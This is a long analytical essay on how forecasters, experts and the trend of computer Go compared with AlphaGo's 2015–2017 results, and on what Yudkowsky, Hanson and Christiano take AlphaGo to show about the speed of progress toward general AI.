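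These questions measured surprise at two different things. The December forecast on Metaculus shows how unlikely people thought it was that a program would reach professional strength so soon. By February they knew that one had, and were unsure only how much better Lee was than Fan and how fast AlphaGo was improving. The crowd was therefore surprised in January but not in March. Someone who in December gave the first event a 27% chance, and the win over Lee a 65% chance if the first event happened, would have given the two together about 18%. Even that is too high for a match in March, because the 27% covered all of 2016.

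### Yudkowsky and the superforecasters

In a 2021 discussion of AI progress, Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee. "Superforecaster" is Good Judgment's name for people with exceptionally accurate records in its forecasting tournaments. Yudkowsky said he had agreed with them at the time and bet money on it, but changed his mind afterwards. He cited the episode as an example of respected forecasters failing to anticipate a sudden advance in AI.

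A commenter looked up the figures of 65% and 64% and called the claim false. The commenter argued that if good forecasters had expected AlphaGo to win and Yudkowsky had not, the episode was a reason to trust them more and him less. Yudkowsky replied that anyone could take part on either site, whereas he remembered what superforecasters in particular had said. He linked to one example but warned that he might be misremembering having read it. Someone else pointed out that the jump on the other Metaculus question, from about 20% to 90%, was still a large surprise, and that Yudkowsky might have misremembered only which match caused it.

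The discussion he linked to, on Good Judgment Open, supports him only in part. In it, a superforecaster gave AlphaGo a 10% chance of winning, later lowered it to 5%, and called this one of his most confident forecasts. He argued that Fan would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet had won two of the informal games against AlphaGo. He also noted that chess programs took nine years to go from first beating an International Master to beating Kasparov, while AlphaGo had five months. He cited a professional, Myungwan Kim, who thought that AlphaGo would stop improving if it played mostly against itself.

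Another participant mentioned that others were estimating 60% or more, and asked why DeepMind would schedule the match for March and put up a million dollars if it expected to lose. The company could have waited a few months. The superforecaster replied that he did not want to read too much into DeepMind's actions. This was probably his worst mistake, because those actions were the best public clue to what the company knew about its newer program.

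One very low forecast can't show what superforecasters as a group believed. On Metaculus, a noticeable cluster of people also chose 20% for the Lee match, but more than four in five gave AlphaGo a higher chance. Yudkowsky may be right about the people he was reading, but nobody has produced a figure for superforecasters alone, and the crowds leaned towards AlphaGo.

### Where the "decade early" claim came from

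Since the day it announced the win over Fan, DeepMind has said that AlphaGo came a decade early. In Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had predicted a computer would need at least another ten years to beat one of the world's elite professionals. *MIT Technology Review* put "a Decade Earlier Than Expected" in its headline. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, made a similar remark, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Hassabis repeated the claim at the time of the Lee match and again in March 2026, on the match's tenth anniversary.

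Coulom seems to have been the only expert whom the press coverage quoted directly. His remark appeared in a *Wired* article that American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014) dates to 12 May 2014. Well before DeepMind used the prediction, Big Think's summary of the article had turned Coulom's "maybe ten years" into a prediction by "experts" of at least ten years. By 2026 Hassabis was saying that many experts had not thought the win *possible* for another decade. This claim is much stronger, because someone who expects a win to take ten years may still think it could happen in two.

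The dates also don't quite support the claim that AlphaGo came a decade early. Ten years from Coulom's 2014 remark would be 2024, which makes AlphaGo eight years early. It was a full decade early only if experts in January 2016 still expected to wait another ten years. Alex Irpan, the tree-search researcher who had found AlphaGo unsurprising, thought it unfair to quote Coulom without mentioning that he spoke before the December 2014 papers on predicting expert moves. Coulom may well have shortened his estimate after reading them.

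Just before the Lee match, Brundage objected more broadly that he knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts expected of computer Go, so claims about "experts" rested on a few selected opinions. He and others had said publicly, well before the Fan Hui announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic. He added that experts' gut feelings about the future of AI have a poor record, and that formal extrapolations usually do better.

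Brundage is right that nobody had surveyed the field, which seriously weakens the claim as DeepMind makes it. But his own evidence is two informal reports and some Twitter posts, which can't show what most experts believed either. The record also gives only weak support to his preference for extrapolation, since Yamashita's calculation came close but Bostrom's missed by as much as Coulom's guess. A fair version of the claim would be that AlphaGo came about eight years earlier than one leading Go programmer and one simple projection suggested, but within the time that at least one well-informed researcher allowed.

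### Who was surprised, and by what

Computer scientists were surprised mostly by when the victory came. Schaeffer and his colleagues had expected machines to catch up eventually, and Levy and Coulom had each given a year or a number of years for it. Stuart Russell told Science News, for its *Year in review* (2016), that the victory had happened "much faster than people expected". But for those who had followed the research, most of this surprise came in January with the result against Fan.

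By March, an outsider could make a good case from published data that AlphaGo would win. Brundage took DeepMind's figures on how AlphaGo's rating rose with more processors and extended them from two seconds of thinking per move to the equivalent of about five minutes. The extended trend reached roughly Lee's level, around 3,500 Elo points, without any improvement to the program. Brundage also expected improvements, and he noted that Hassabis seemed confident and could compare the new version with the old one. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning.

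AlphaGo's strength surprised professional Go players, even though they knew it had beaten Fan. After the second game, Hyung Gu Lynn of the University of British Columbia wrote that top professionals, including Lee, had been confident of an overwhelming human victory. Lee said he was "nearly speechless". Professionals could judge the October games against Fan better than anyone, and many saw weaknesses that they expected Lee to exploit, but the version Lee faced in March was stronger.

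Amateur players were similarly doubtful. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, Uberdude (2016) polled members of Life in 19x19, an online Go forum, after the Fan Hui announcement. Of 113 voters, 71% chose Lee, 20% chose AlphaGo, and the rest thought it too close to call. These shares don't measure how likely voters thought an AlphaGo win was, because if every member had given AlphaGo a 40% chance, all of them would have voted for Lee.

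Forecasts in the thread also depended heavily on how much people assumed AlphaGo would improve over the winter. One member started from a rating site that gave Fan a 3% chance of winning a game against Lee, and gave AlphaGo 5%. Lee's chance of winning all five games would then be 0.95⁵, or 77%. The member admitted that 5% would be far too low if the program was still improving quickly. Uberdude, an amateur 4 dan, had heard that AlphaGo was only about 3 dan in February 2015. He reasoned that if it had improved from there to beating Fan in eight months, it might improve a lot more in the next five.

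Forum members voted very differently before the 2017 matches in Wuzhen. In pookpooi's poll, *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China* (2017), 87% of 53 voters expected AlphaGo to beat both Ke Jie and a team of Chinese professionals. One member defended the earlier vote, saying he had chosen "too close to call" only because there was no option for having too little information.

The forecasting crowds were mildly surprised in January and had expected AlphaGo to win in March, but some of them then became too confident in it. After AlphaGo had won the first two games, 73 people answered Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* and put the chance at 25%. If the games were independent, that gave Lee about a 9% chance in each, down from about 42% implied by the earlier 65% forecast that AlphaGo would win the match. Lee lost the third game and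 won the fourth.

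## How far AlphaGo stood above the trend

AlphaGo may have surprised people because they had misread a steady trend, or because AlphaGo broke the trend. To tell which, we need to know how fast Go programs were improving before DeepMind started working on Go. This is harder to establish than for chess, because for decades Go programs rarely played rated games against people.

### One stone a year

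According to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Grace published it nearly two years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, so she did not choose the measure with AlphaGo in mind.

The records behind the figure are poor. For the early years, Grace relied on estimates from a Go wiki and from the programmer David Fotland, who warned that the early data were bad. Until 2000, the winner of an annual computer tournament could also play strong teenagers for prize money, with a handicap. The handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another time did not fall for three years. The best data come from the KGS server, where the program Zen19 held 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012).

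Official matches between programs and people are another source, and computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots them from 1989. It warns that the human players' ranks come from several quite different national systems. The programs' hardware also varied, from two-core laptops to the 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors that AlphaGo used against Fan Hui. Records like these can support an average over decades, but not a claim about any particular year.

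About half of the improvement probably came from faster computers. Grace reports that doubling a program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains as the program got stronger. But faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info, because the programs couldn't make good use of the extra speed until Monte Carlo tree search arrived.

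Progress then slowed. When Silver and colleagues tested the leading commercial programs in 2015, the highest rank that either Crazy Stone or Zen had reached on KGS was 6 dan, only one rank above Zen's level in 2012. On the thirty-year trend, they would have been between 8 and 9 dan. The size of AlphaGo's lead therefore depends on whether one compares it with the long-term trend or with the other programs that existed at the time.

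### Christiano's calculation

In a written discussion with Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in September 2021, Christiano estimated how far AlphaGo stood above the trend. In the transcript, "Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky", he says he thinks Yudkowsky is overestimating the jump, but his own estimate then roughly doubles during the conversation.

Christiano first measured the improvement in stones. The best programs were at 4 to 5 amateur dan in 2012, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was 4 to 5 stones stronger. He attributed one of those stones to greater computing power during play. The earlier trend would have added about four stones in that time anyway, so by this measure AlphaGo was hardly ahead of it. Christiano thought the best humans were only another stone or two stronger, and that DeepMind could close much of that gap with still more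 computing power.

He admitted that this understated the jump, because the 2015 AlphaGo was a prototype still improving quickly. The best system of 2017 was about 8 stones stronger, which put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend. He thought computing power explained about three of those stones. He first called this six years ahead of schedule, then settled on five years ahead of the nearest competition.

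Later in the conversation he redid the sum in Elo points. DeepMind rated the 2017 system about 3,200 points above what he took to be a 2012 program, and he put the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

The 5 is the number of years from 2012 to 2017. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play and some more for inflated ratings, which left 7 to 9 years. He later added that his best guess, "all things considered", was probably 10 years. He did not show how he got from 7–9 to 10, but he said he had also understated how much of the gap lay below Lee Sedol's level.

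Christiano calls the 2017 system AlphaZero, but the paper he links to and the ratings are for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero is a more general program that learned chess and shogi as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced it two months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. A rough estimate in *AlphaZero paper published in journal*, a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, puts AlphaZero at about 4,500 on DeepMind's scale, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. Using the lower rating would reduce Christiano's answer by more than three years.

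Christiano's "2012 system" also seems to be mislabelled. The program about 3,200 points below AlphaGo Zero is Crazy Stone, rated 1,929, and DeepMind tested the 2015 edition. Counting from 2015, AlphaGo Zero made 16 years of progress in about two, which put it 14 years ahead. Programs from 2012 were about one rank weaker, which suggests a rating of roughly 1,700. Counting from 2012 with that rating, AlphaGo Zero made 17 years of progress in a little under six, which put it between 11 and 12 years ahead. Christiano's figure of 11 years is therefore about right compared with the long trend, but too low compared with the programs of 2015.

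The ratings may be inflated. A program that trains against itself can learn to exploit its own earlier weaknesses, so it beats its predecessor more often than it would beat an equally strong unrelated program. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* acknowledges this bias and says DeepMind included the matches against Fan and Lee to calibrate the scale against human players. No games against humans calibrate the ratings above that level. *truth from zero* (2017) notes that AlphaGo Zero's rating is more than 1,500 points above the best humans'. By the Elo formula, the best human would win about one game in 5,600, a rate too low for any match to test.

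### Stones, Elo points and the 2012 baseline

Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in handicap stones. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like if people had measured it in pawn handicaps, and worried that somebody had searched for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable in hindsight. Going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in four years seemed to him an enormous leap. He also doubted that programs had been 5 dan in 2012, and suspected they had earned the rank under favourable conditions, such as timed games.

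Christiano answered that by a "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, the gap between neighbouring amateur ranks, rather than an actual handicap. He took the conversion from DeepMind and did not entirely believe it either. He also pointed out that the graph showing progress of one stone a year was older than AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the explanation of "stone". Christiano then did the calculation in Elo points and got a larger jump.

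Yudkowsky was right that the measure matters. computer-go.info assumes that one professional grade is worth a third of a stone, which makes a professional 9 dan equal to an amateur 9 dan. A program at 5 dan in 2012 that gained a stone a year would have reached that level in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee. In Elo points, Brundage put Lee at around 3,500, and a program that started 2012 at 1,700 and gained 200 to 230 points a year would have reached that rating between late 2019 and early 2021. On this measure, AlphaGo's victory came about four or five years early.

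DeepMind's handicap games show why the two measures disagree. Four handicap stones raised Pachi's rating by 458 Elo points, Zen's by 525 and Crazy Stone's by 597. Pachi was the weakest of the three and Crazy Stone the strongest, so a stone seems to be worth more Elo points to a better player. If so, equal gains in stones become increasingly large gains in Elo as players improve. Elo is the better guide to who would win an even match, which is what people wanted to know about AlphaGo and Lee.

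But DeepMind's rating scale may exaggerate the gap between the older programs and professionals. In DeepMind's tests, Crazy Stone was rated 2,526 with a four-stone handicap. At that rating, it should beat even a professional 300 points weaker than Lee only about once in fifty games. Yet with four stones, Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda in 2014 and Zen beat Masaki Takemiya in 2012, both professional 9 dans. These are only two games, against players past their best, but they suggest that the old trend would have reached Lee's level somewhat before 2020.

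The Takemiya game supports the 5 dan rank that Yudkowsky doubted. Beating a professional 9 dan with a four-stone handicap suggests a strength of about 5½ dan, on computer-go.info's assumptions. His doubt was reasonable, because Zen first reached 5 dan in 2011 by playing 15 seconds per move, and fast games tend to favour computers.

### How much computing power explains

Before the match with Lee, Brundage argued that much of AlphaGo's apparent lead came from its hardware. In DeepMind's tournament, Crazy Stone used 32 processors and no graphics processors. AlphaGo's weakest single-machine version had one graphics processor, and Brundage judged it only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. It might not have been better than the newest version of Zen. The largest version had 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than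 earlier programs on equal hardware, but nobody could tell by how much.

Silver and colleagues published ratings for AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, giving it two seconds per move.

| Graphics processors | Ordinary processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
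| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

A second graphics processor added 557 points, more than the next 278 combined. The weakest version was probably held back because 40 search threads shared one graphics processor to run the neural networks, so it is a misleading basis for comparison. With two graphics processors, which a hobbyist could have bought, AlphaGo was about 800 points above Crazy Stone, or around four years of progress at the old rate, with both programs given five seconds per move. Brundage was right that hardware made a large difference, but AlphaGo would still have been far ahead without a giant cluster.

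If about half of the one stone gained each year came from faster computers, the old trend already includes steady hardware growth. An adjustment for AlphaGo's hardware should therefore subtract only the gain from hardware beyond that usual growth. Subtracting the gain from all of its hardware while leaving the trend unchanged would understate how far AlphaGo stood above the trend.

Brundage also wanted to adjust for AlphaGo's large collection of human games and its large team. When Grace surveyed the field in 2013, most Go programs were made by one person, two people or a university group.

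These adjustments change how much credit AlphaGo's algorithms deserve, but not the size of the observed jump. If a large team with a thousand processors beats a hobbyist's program by 1,200 points, some of those points come from better ideas and the rest from money. Lee played against the combined result, so anyone forecasting when a machine would beat him had to predict the program's total strength.

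Computing power during play explains the later versions less well. A chart from DeepMind (2017) shows power consumption falling from over 40,000 watts for the version that played Fan to about 10,000 for the one that played Lee, and to a small fraction of that for the 2017 versions. Better network designs mattered a great deal. DeepMind trained four networks on the same set of games and found that using a residual network, a design from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. Together, these gains equal about six years of progress at the old rate. Training still took a lot of computing power, since AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in 40 days. Christiano's two-year correction covers only the hardware used during play.

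### How long programs took to pass human players

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to better than every human player. Grace dates the first program to 1968, thinks programs were better than human beginners by 1987, and takes 2017 as the year they became better than everyone.

She chose 2017 out of caution. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten Ke Jie. If Master could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, Zero should beat him more than half the time. Counting from the Lee match would shorten the crossing by only a year.

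Programs spent little of those decades near the level of the best players. The whole professional scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan, covers less than three stones on computer-go.info's assumptions. Even at one stone a year, a program that had just reached professional level would have caught up with the best players within three years. AlphaGo took five months to go from beating Fan to beating Lee. Brundage suggested that people occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill. He thought that if DeepMind had started the project ten or twenty years later, better hardware might have taken the same algorithms straight from amateur to superhuman strength.

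### Whether a measured curve could have predicted the result

Years before AlphaGo, researchers had measured how Go programs improved with computing power. If each doubling added 100 rating points, which is generous because the gains shrink, Crazy Stone would have needed about 18 doublings, or roughly 280,000 times as much computing power, to match the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. A forecaster who trusted this curve would have expected to wait decades. The curve may well have been accurate for the programs it described, but DeepMind built a different kind of program.

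Once DeepMind had published its own measurements, outsiders could extend a more useful curve, as Brundage did before the Lee match. He considered an increase from two seconds to five minutes per move, which is about seven doublings of thinking time, so AlphaGo needed to gain only about 46 points per doubling to reach Lee's level. The gain between the two largest versions in DeepMind's table was about 42 points per doubling.

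Brundage's forecast was correct, but AlphaGo's improvement came from more than extra search time. For the Lee match, DeepMind used larger networks and trained the value network on games that AlphaGo had played with its full search, repeating the process several times. The new version was 595 points stronger than the October version even at five seconds per move, and nobody could have predicted that gain from a hardware trend.

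Later experiments tested how predictably this kind of program improves when the algorithm stays fixed. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained small versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 cells. Strength rose steadily with computing power until play was nearly perfect, and results on small boards predicted results on larger ones. Before play neared perfection, a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two games in three, a lead of about 120 Elo points. Jones also found that extra training could replace extra search during play.

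In 2022, Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, where the strength of AlphaZero programs followed a power law in network size and computing power. AlphaGo Zero also improved smoothly during training, and after 36 hours it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee.

These studies suggest that a laboratory with a working algorithm could forecast a strong Go program from experiments on small boards, which take little compute. Outsiders in 2014 had no such algorithm to measure. They also couldn't have known that these curves would be smooth, because the studies came after AlphaGo.

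### The lead of each version

The next table shows each version of AlphaGo separately. It assumes that programs had a rating of 1,700 at the start of 2012 and that the old trend was 200 to 230 points a year, a range that covers both Christiano's rate and one stone a year using DeepMind's conversion. The figures include the effect of all the hardware and are not adjusted for inflated ratings.

| Program | Date | Elo rating | Gain over previous row, in years of old progress | Position relative to the 2012 trend |
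|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1,929 | – | 2–3 years behind |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 5–6 | About 3 years ahead |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | About 3 | 5–6 years ahead |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 5–6 | 9–11 years ahead |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | About 1½ | 9–12 years ahead |

By a fair estimate, AlphaGo was about three years ahead of the long trend when it beat Fan Hui in October 2015 and five or six years ahead when it beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Compared with the commercial programs of 2015, it was five to six years ahead in the first match and eight to nine in the second. On a single machine, the October version would have been about 250 Elo points weaker, which would have reduced its lead by roughly a year.

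For 2017, Christiano's final figure of about ten years is reasonable, though his corrections for hardware and inflated ratings could reduce it to seven. No single step in the table reaches ten years, so AlphaGo would not be among the jumps of more than ten years that AI Impacts counted. But four large steps came within about two years. From October 2015 to October 2017, AlphaGo gained about 1,000 Elo points a year, roughly five times the old rate.

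## What AlphaGo is taken to show about general AI

AlphaGo put one laboratory several years ahead of the trend in a single board game. That lead is evidence about general AI only if progress in Go resembles progress in other intellectual work. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano accept roughly the same facts about AlphaGo, but each thinks its development resembles a different kind of progress.

### Yudkowsky's case from AlphaGo Zero

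Yudkowsky called AlphaGo a big deal in early 2016, soon after DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui. He reasoned that people learn Go with the same brain they use for everything else, so a program that learned it in a similar way might have captured a foundation of general intelligence. A commenter in *[Link] AlphaGo*, a forum thread from that winter, objected that the same argument would have applied to chess. When programs beat the best checkers and chess players, people thought that searching through huge numbers of possibilities was the foundation of intelligence. Chess players use the same brain as Go players, so this reasoning would have led people to expect general AI decades too early.

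In October 2017, in the week DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky (2017) made a fuller argument in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, using the program as evidence against Hanson's view. As Yudkowsky remembered their debate, Hanson thought an AI's overall design, or "architecture", mattered less than accumulated knowledge of each field and specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design than its predecessors, with one neural network instead of two. It ignored everything people had learned about Go, including the joseki, standard sequences of moves that players had refined over centuries, and it played better than the versions that had learned from people. One laboratory built it, and it passed human level after three days of self-play.

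Yudkowsky also stressed how quickly Go programs had improved. In about two years, they went from never having beaten a professional to being too strong for any human opponent. Most of his case for a fast takeoff had been about an AI that improves itself, but this progress happened without any AI redesigning itself. He had lost money betting against AlphaGo, and he concluded that the truth was even further from Hanson's view than his own position was.

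The claim about simplicity is mostly right. AlphaGo Zero contained no hand-written knowledge of Go strategy, but it had the exact rules and a hand-written search algorithm. DeepMind rated the network at 3,055 Elo without search and the full program at 5,185, so search added more than 2,000 points.

It is less clear that one laboratory did this alone. Go programmers elsewhere had invented Monte Carlo tree search, and researchers at Microsoft had invented the residual networks that added over 600 points. Yudkowsky acknowledged that DeepMind was using existing ideas, but thought its advantage came from Google's chips, from knowing how to make such ideas work, or both. The advantage was short-lived once DeepMind published the method. In May 2018 Facebook released a free program of the same kind, which had won all 14 of its games against leading professionals. That fits Hanson's expectation that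 methods spread, though DeepMind could have kept its lead longer by publishing nothing.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three days of training, or about 19 a second. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay compared this with all of human experience. If 120 million people each played two games a day for 60 years, they would play about 5 trillion games, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero. Other commenters replied that people learn mostly by solving problems and analysing games, so the number of games means little. But one person playing two games a day for 60 years would play only about 44,000 games, less than a hundredth of AlphaGo Zero's total. AlphaGo Zero learned quickly because it played games so fast, even though it learned less from each game than a person does.

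Yudkowsky expected critics to say that Go is a closed system, whereas the real world is full of facts that people took centuries to collect. He answered that people also took centuries to learn Go, even though the rules contained everything they needed. He thought that anyone who expected the need for such facts to slow AI down should write down that assumption, because the world would end if it were false.

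But AlphaGo Zero could do without human knowledge because it had the rules of Go. It could rediscover joseki, the standard corner sequences, by playing, while no program can work out the street plan of Beijing or the result of a clinical trial by computation alone. A general AI would have to collect such facts itself or get them from people. Reading them might not take long, so AlphaGo Zero doesn't show how much the need for human knowledge would slow a general AI down.

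*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, defends the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's old interest in self-improving AI. Both worked at the institute, an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. They describe self-improvement as a cautious argument that AI would eventually leave human culture far behind, and say AlphaZero showed that a program could do this without self-improvement. A commenter replied that the institute had also expected AI to arrive through self-improvement, since in 2006 it was seeking money to build a self-improving AI. AlphaGo thus supports Yudkowsky's expectation that progress would be fast, but not his view that self-improvement was the most likely mechanism.

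### Hanson's firms, nations and tools

After AlphaGo, Hanson still doubted that one small system could overtake the rest of the world. In 2016, replying to Yudkowsky's first comments on the program, he compared firms with nations. A small, secretive team can sometimes greatly improve one of its firm's products, so a firm's progress is uneven. A nation's total output combines the work of many teams, so no single invention changes it much. Hanson thought AlphaGo was like a product, while general AI would need a range of abilities more like a nation's. If so, a large jump in Go would be fairly ordinary and a poor guide to general AI.

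This comparison assumes that a broad system has to be a collection of narrow ones, in the way that a nation can do many things because it contains many specialists. But a person can learn several trades with one brain. If general AI learns as a person does, one improvement in how it learns could raise all its abilities together.

Hanson attributes much of human ability to culture. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Peter McCluskey said he thought the evidence increasingly supported Hanson, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. The book describes tests in which three-year-old children did slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most mental tasks, and better only at learning from others. If a talent for learning from others separates people from apes, much of what people can do depends on what earlier generations discovered. A general AI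 would need that knowledge too, though it might absorb it much faster than a child.

When AlphaGo Zero appeared, Hanson described it as one more simple, general tool. Programmers already had many tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. Most real software combines such tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. Hanson therefore argued that even the team that found the last simple tool would not race ahead of everyone else. He conceded that nobody could easily prove either his view or the opposing one wrong.

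One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had *removed* complexity. Game programs used to contain elaborate knowledge of each game, and a single learning method had replaced it and played better. Hanson counted this as learning N + 1 simple tools instead of N. Another reader thought it was at least the third such case, because neural networks had already had a similar effect on image recognition and Atari video games.

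Other game programs fit Hanson's picture of many small gains better than AlphaGo does. The program that beat the best human players at Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers, gained about 400 Elo points in its last year of development. Two changes added about 80 points each, a few others added 25 to 35 each, and the rest came from many smaller ones. By comparison, AlphaGo's value network alone added 474 points.

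### How lumpy progress changes the odds

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson admits that AlphaGo was a "lump", a bigger advance than smooth progress shared among all teams would produce. But he considers it no more unusual than other lumps in 70 years of computing. He compares it with jumps in the speed or efficiency of the best locomotives since about 1800, the largest of which make up a small fraction of the total improvement. Similarly, the most-cited papers in every academic field receive a fairly small share of all citations.

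Citations measure how often researchers mention an idea, not how much it improves a machine, so they are a doubtful guide. Grace's study of historical trends is more relevant. Large jumps accounted for 14% of progress on average in the trends she examined, even though she had looked for trends likely to contain such jumps.

Lumpiness matters to Hanson because it affects the chance of an early surprise. Suppose human-level AI will take 200 years on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance that it will come next year is about 1 in 200, which would justify preparing now. If it depends on many smaller advances, an early arrival would require a long run of luck.

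The table extends this example to the next ten years. It assumes that general AI needs a certain number of equally difficult discoveries, and that each could come at any time once the previous one has been made.

| Discoveries still needed | Chance within ten years if the average total wait is 200 years | Chance within ten years if the average total wait is 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 39% |
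| 2 | 0.5% | 26% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 14% |

Dividing the work into four steps practically rules out an early surprise if the average wait is long, but leaves a substantial chance of one if the wait is short. Hanson's confidence therefore depends heavily on his estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away, and we can't tell from AlphaGo's lumpiness whether that estimate is right.

Hanson supported his argument partly with the opinions of experienced researchers. They could list the simplifications that made Go easier than other problems, and he said he would be very surprised to hear any of them claim that AI was almost there. He thought newcomers tend to assume that a machine that matches people at one thing can soon match them at everything, as some researchers had assumed about chess in the 1960s. Expert opinion has since become less reassuring. By 2026, Hassabis was suggesting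 that general AI might need only one or two more major breakthroughs.

### A neglected game and a large industry

In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump mainly to the "extremely little investment in playing better go" before it. A company with a large team and a thousand processors could therefore skip several years of ordinary progress.

Christiano distinguished innovations from industries. An innovation starts small, with few people working on it, and can improve suddenly. If it proves valuable, it attracts money and competitors, and progress becomes steadier. By the time a technology has large effects on the world, it has usually become an industry. He thought AI was already well into this change. AlexNet had suddenly altered people's expectations in 2012, but by 2021 a typical new idea increasingly helped about as much as making the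 model modestly larger.

Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction described their disagreement, but he expected general AI to behave more like an innovation and compared it to the Wright brothers' aeroplane. In his view, AI might have little effect on world output until it could bypass the existing economy. Christiano answered that the Wrights' aeroplane had to improve a great deal before it mattered, and that aviation became an industry during that time. He added that few people had been working on aeroplanes because early ones were of so little use.

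Christiano also thought Yudkowsky was treating nuclear weapons as the model for AI when almost every other important technology had developed differently. Yudkowsky agreed that he expected AI to be different. He said that if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons, he would worry about it no more than he worried about them. Christiano complained that this view still gave no short-term prediction about how AI would look different.

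Neglect is a reasonable explanation for the jump in Go performance, but it is easy to apply in hindsight. Programmers had worked on Go for decades, and Facebook entered the field before DeepMind announced its success. A forecaster who relies on this explanation has to say beforehand how much investment makes large jumps in a field unlikely.

### AlphaZero and chess

Chess offers a rough check on Christiano's explanation, because DeepMind applied almost the same method to a game that programmers had studied much more intensively. This also tested how general the method was. In October 2017, a commenter called Zvi wrote under Yudkowsky's essay that the method should work for chess with almost no changes. But another commenter, gjm, expected Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, to win on equal hardware, because a chess program can judge a position fairly well by counting pieces and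 a fast search is very effective.

Less than two months later, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had trained for under a day and then beaten Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Zvi was right that the method would carry over to chess. But gjm estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power, or around 12 doublings. If each doubling added 20 Elo points, Stockfish would have gained about 240 points from the same resources. This estimate is crude because AlphaZero's chips specialise in arithmetic that Stockfish couldn't have used. gjm concluded that chess programs might still play best without a neural network. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small one, which made the program stronger.

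AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish, counting draws as half, a lead of 100 Elo points. Grace's 2013 survey found that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for decades, so the lead equalled about two years of ordinary progress. AlphaGo Zero was about 14 years ahead of the commercial Go programs of 2015. Similar methods from the same company produced a much smaller advance in chess, where earlier investment had been greater, as Christiano's explanation would predict.

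The difference may have other causes. Strong chess programs draw most of their games against each other, which limits how large a lead can appear. Yudkowsky also pointed out that DeepMind's work on chess aimed at generality rather than maximum strength. He had guessed that chess ratings would jump when the Alpha programs arrived, but said he had no strong opinion.

A two-year lead in chess is small by AI Impacts' measure of discontinuities. Its chess trend can't show AlphaZero's effect, because it uses SSDF ratings and DeepMind never released AlphaZero for outsiders to test. AlphaZero might look more impressive on a measure of generality, since one method mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. But a count of games mastered that goes from one to three starts so close to zero that almost any increase would look like a discontinuity.

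### A breakthrough outside the competition

Competition can smooth progress only in what companies compete on. A reader who quoted Yudkowsky's essay in a later forum discussion suggested that the AI industry might be pursuing a shallow kind of intelligence that is useful to customers. A deeper kind might have little commercial value until it was nearly complete, so few people would work on it. It could then improve suddenly, as Go programs did, while the rest of the industry progressed steadily.

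Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, develops a similar idea in detail in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different method, closer to how the human brain learns, eventually will. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system. He also expects no more than about 30 person-years of research between when the new method starts to look impressive and when it far surpasses people.

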